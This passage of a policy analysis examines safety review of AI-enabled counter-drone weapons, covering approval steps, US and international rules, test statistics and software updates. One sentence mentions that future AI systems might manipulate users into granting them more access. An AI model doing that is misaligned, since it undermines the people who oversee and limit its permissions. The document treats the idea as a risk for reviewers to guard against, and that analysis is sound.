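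Engineers can seldom calculate how often software will fail, so the standard also rates software by how much control it has. A detector that sounds a siren would probably count as only influencing people's decisions. One that fires a gun would fall in one of the top two of five control categories, depending on whether anyone has time to stop it. For a hazard that could kill someone, either of those top two categories calls for the most thorough analysis, including a check of the code. But checking a learned model's code reveals fairly little, because most of the model's behaviour comes from its weights.

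The standard has long been used, but mainly for hardware and conventional software. It also allows a high risk to remain if an authorized official accepts it. The official's signature helps investigators establish who is responsible but doesn't reduce the risk.

### From a siren to an interceptor gun

Stix and colleagues offer a method for deciding what to review when a system's setting changes. Two of its steps concern deployment context, two concern affordances and two concern permissions.

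The table applies them, in that order, to a base that connects its drone siren to an interceptor gun, which fires unless a guard objects. The tests are illustrative.

| Step | What changes | New test or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the use and environment | The tool now fires into airspace that friendly aircraft share | Run it for a month with the gun disconnected, and count how often it would have fired at friendly objects |
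| Trace how a failure could spread | A camera fault can now start a shot, and other units may think an attack has begun | Feed in false tracks and cut the radio link, then check that the gun doesn't fire |
| Decide whether the connection is necessary | The detector gains a link to the gun | Compare it with a trained crew that aims the gun after hearing the siren |
| List what else the connection allows | The gun could fire towards the runway or nearby houses | Fit mechanical stops and try to make the gun point past them |
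| Grant the minimum permission | The tool can fire as well as warn | Allow automatic fire only in set areas and during a declared attack |
| Weigh the loss of human oversight | The guard has a few seconds to object | Hold timed drills with planted errors, and count how many the guard stops |

Stix and colleagues add a step for future systems that might manipulate users into granting them more access. This step matters little for a detector that has no way to converse with users, but would matter more if the base added a language model to brief the guards.

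Under current American rules, the approvals depend on how officials classify the gun. The siren alone isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't apply to it. Once the siren system is connected to the gun, it needs weapons testing and a legal review, and the service's acquisition head may have to accept the safety risk. But the gun probably wouldn't need senior review by the three top officials, because a guard supervises it and it defends a crewed base against drones. Those officials might therefore never see the change from sounding a siren to firing a gun, which is probably the most dangerous change in the system's history.

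Their office could still ask whether a guard who has three seconds to intervene is really supervising the gun. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that lets operators intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". If guards stopped only two of ten planted errors in a drill, it would be hard to argue that the gun met this definition. Navy crews would probably want more time, since they involve several people in identifying a track even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode.

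A sensible approval would also list the events that suspend automatic fire:

- The gun fires at a friendly object, or comes close to doing so.
- Engineers change the model, the cameras or the aiming software.
- The base loses its flight schedules or its transponder receiver.
- Friendly air traffic doubles, or the enemy starts using decoys.
- Guards veto far more shots than the approval assumed. If it assumed four mistaken shots a month, ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.
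- The approval reaches its expiry date.

Suspension should return the system to sounding the siren. It should also remove the permission to fire, not just disconnect the gun the way commanders disconnected Patriot's launchers in 2003.

Some of these limits have more evidence than others. Officials' accounts of the laser tests at White Sands support automatic blocks on unsafe shots. The 2003 shootdown supports separate controls for connections and permissions, but it is a single case. The full set of steps remains a reasoned proposal, and nobody has published a comparison of bases with and without it.

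### Binding duties and voluntary promises

The U.S. Congress has created a duty tied more directly to how the military uses AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law, ordered the Pentagon to set up a team by 1 June 2026 to assess AI models. The team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, must write testing procedures, match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, and develop a process for submitting and approving uses.

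The framework is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess all its "major" AI systems. Maven, which has 100,000 users, seems to qualify. If Maven were assessed at the deadline, the assessment would come almost two years after the war with Iran began. The team closes at the end of 2030, and another office takes over its work.

A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and is tied to an important information system. A siren and gun that 40 guards operate would probably not qualify, though they could kill people. The section also doesn't specify what happens to a system that does badly in its assessment.

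The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the act's ban on AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for some research and security work. The ban depends on the supplier, so it applies equally to AI used for a travel form and AI used for a target list. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note that the act also creates a committee of senior officials to set policy on the risks of advanced AI.

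International commitments are much weaker. Parties to a UN treaty on conventional weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. The principles keep humans responsible for decisions and call for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment, but they aren't legally binding. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, which would include decision aids. The resolution restated existing duties but didn't set up a body to check compliance.

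UN leaders had wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security wrote in July that governments had made modest progress but hadn't reached that goal, partly because they disagree about definitions. The expert group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so one state can block a text. Members of its parent treaty were due to consider the group's work in November 2026, but any new agreement would bind only states that ratified it. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force by the end of the year.

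The Netherlands and South Korea launched a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint" at the 2024 summit in Seoul. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in Spain endorsed its declaration, which called for risk assessments, testing and clear chains of command. The United States and China didn't endorse it.

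| Rule or commitment | Who has to follow it | Public evidence that it prevents mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | States that have joined the protocol | Almost none, because few states publish reviews |
| DoDD 3000.09 | The Pentagon, which can grant waivers | None for the senior review |
| Military Standard 882E | Pentagon programmes that have to apply it | A long record of use, but little on learned models |
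| Section 1533 | The Pentagon, under a statute | None yet; the framework isn't due until 2027 |
| UN principles and REAIM declarations | Nobody is legally bound | None measured |
| Stix and colleagues' steps | Nobody, unless a military adopts them | Arguments, but no trials |

### Is there time for another review?

Repeated reviews can delay a defence that people need immediately. Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment addresses this problem. ExecutiveGov reports that legal reviews should take no more than ten days once lawyers have the information they need, and that officials can grant interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* carries what appears to be the department's announcement, which rules out repeat safety reviews for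 the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

That is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate paperwork, and connecting a siren to a gun should clearly count as a material change. Smaller changes, such as moving the gun 200 metres or starting to leave it on at night, are harder to judge. A service that wants the gun quickly has a reason to call such changes immaterial.

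Officials may also find it easier to approve a request than to refuse it. Vincent describes the corrected memo of 5 November, which tells them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Recording the risk of delay is sensible, because an undefended base can lose people too. But officials should also record on the same form how many friendly aircraft the weapon would endanger if approved.

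The harm from delaying approval depends on the base. Suppose the earlier figures for the besieged and quiet bases each cover 100 days, and a review takes ten days. In ten days of automatic fire, the besieged base would face about 100 threats and fire at 0.01 friendly objects on average, while the quiet base would face one threat and fire at four friendly objects. Interim approval of automatic fire makes sense at the besieged base, but the quiet base can keep using its siren until the review is finished.

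Realistic tests are also scarce, especially for rare events. To show with 95% confidence that the gun would fire at fewer than one in 400,000 crewed aircraft, testers would need about 1.2 million harmless passes without a mistake. Only 400 such passes would occur in the lifetime of the quiet base's gun. Real attacks are even rarer. If the detector caught all ten threats in a trial, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%.

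Testers can get more data by flying their own drones, replaying recordings and running simulations. None of these fully replaces ordinary use, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that developers who keep adjusting a model to one test setting may make it worse elsewhere. The base should therefore keep some recordings that the developers never see, and collect new ones when the season or traffic changes.

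The Pentagon also plans to learn from operations. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which officials promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems expand. Combat tests systems under real conditions, but an army that first discovers a fault there has already put soldiers or civilians at risk. The army may also miss mistakes if nobody checks who was hit.

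Secrecy makes outside checks difficult, but it is sometimes justified. If the base published the camera angles at which its detector fails, an enemy could use them. Other secrecy is harder to justify. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that officials revised in April 2026. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. It describes systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

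Members of Congress can see more than the public because, according to Lawfare, section 1061 of the same defence law gives them greater oversight of autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, waivers and refusals each year without revealing any weapon's weaknesses. It released one such number in 2019, when it said that no weapon had needed senior review.

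Frequent updates create a different problem, because a 90-day review can't keep up with a model that changes every 30 days. ExecutiveGov reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon adopted a software policy that builds operational testing into update delivery. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These rules mainly cover how teams write and deliver software. A program can pass every code check and still have an image model that mistakes a new type of friendly aircraft for a drone.

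The base could let the siren use each update after a day of automated tests, while keeping the gun on the last version that passed a full review. Guards could then compare the two, and if the new model kept raising alarms that the old one didn't, engineers could examine those cases before the update controlled a weapon. However, the gun would sometimes run on an older, less accurate model. If the enemy introduced a drone that only the new model recognised, the commander would have to decide whether to request urgent approval or have the crew aim by hand.
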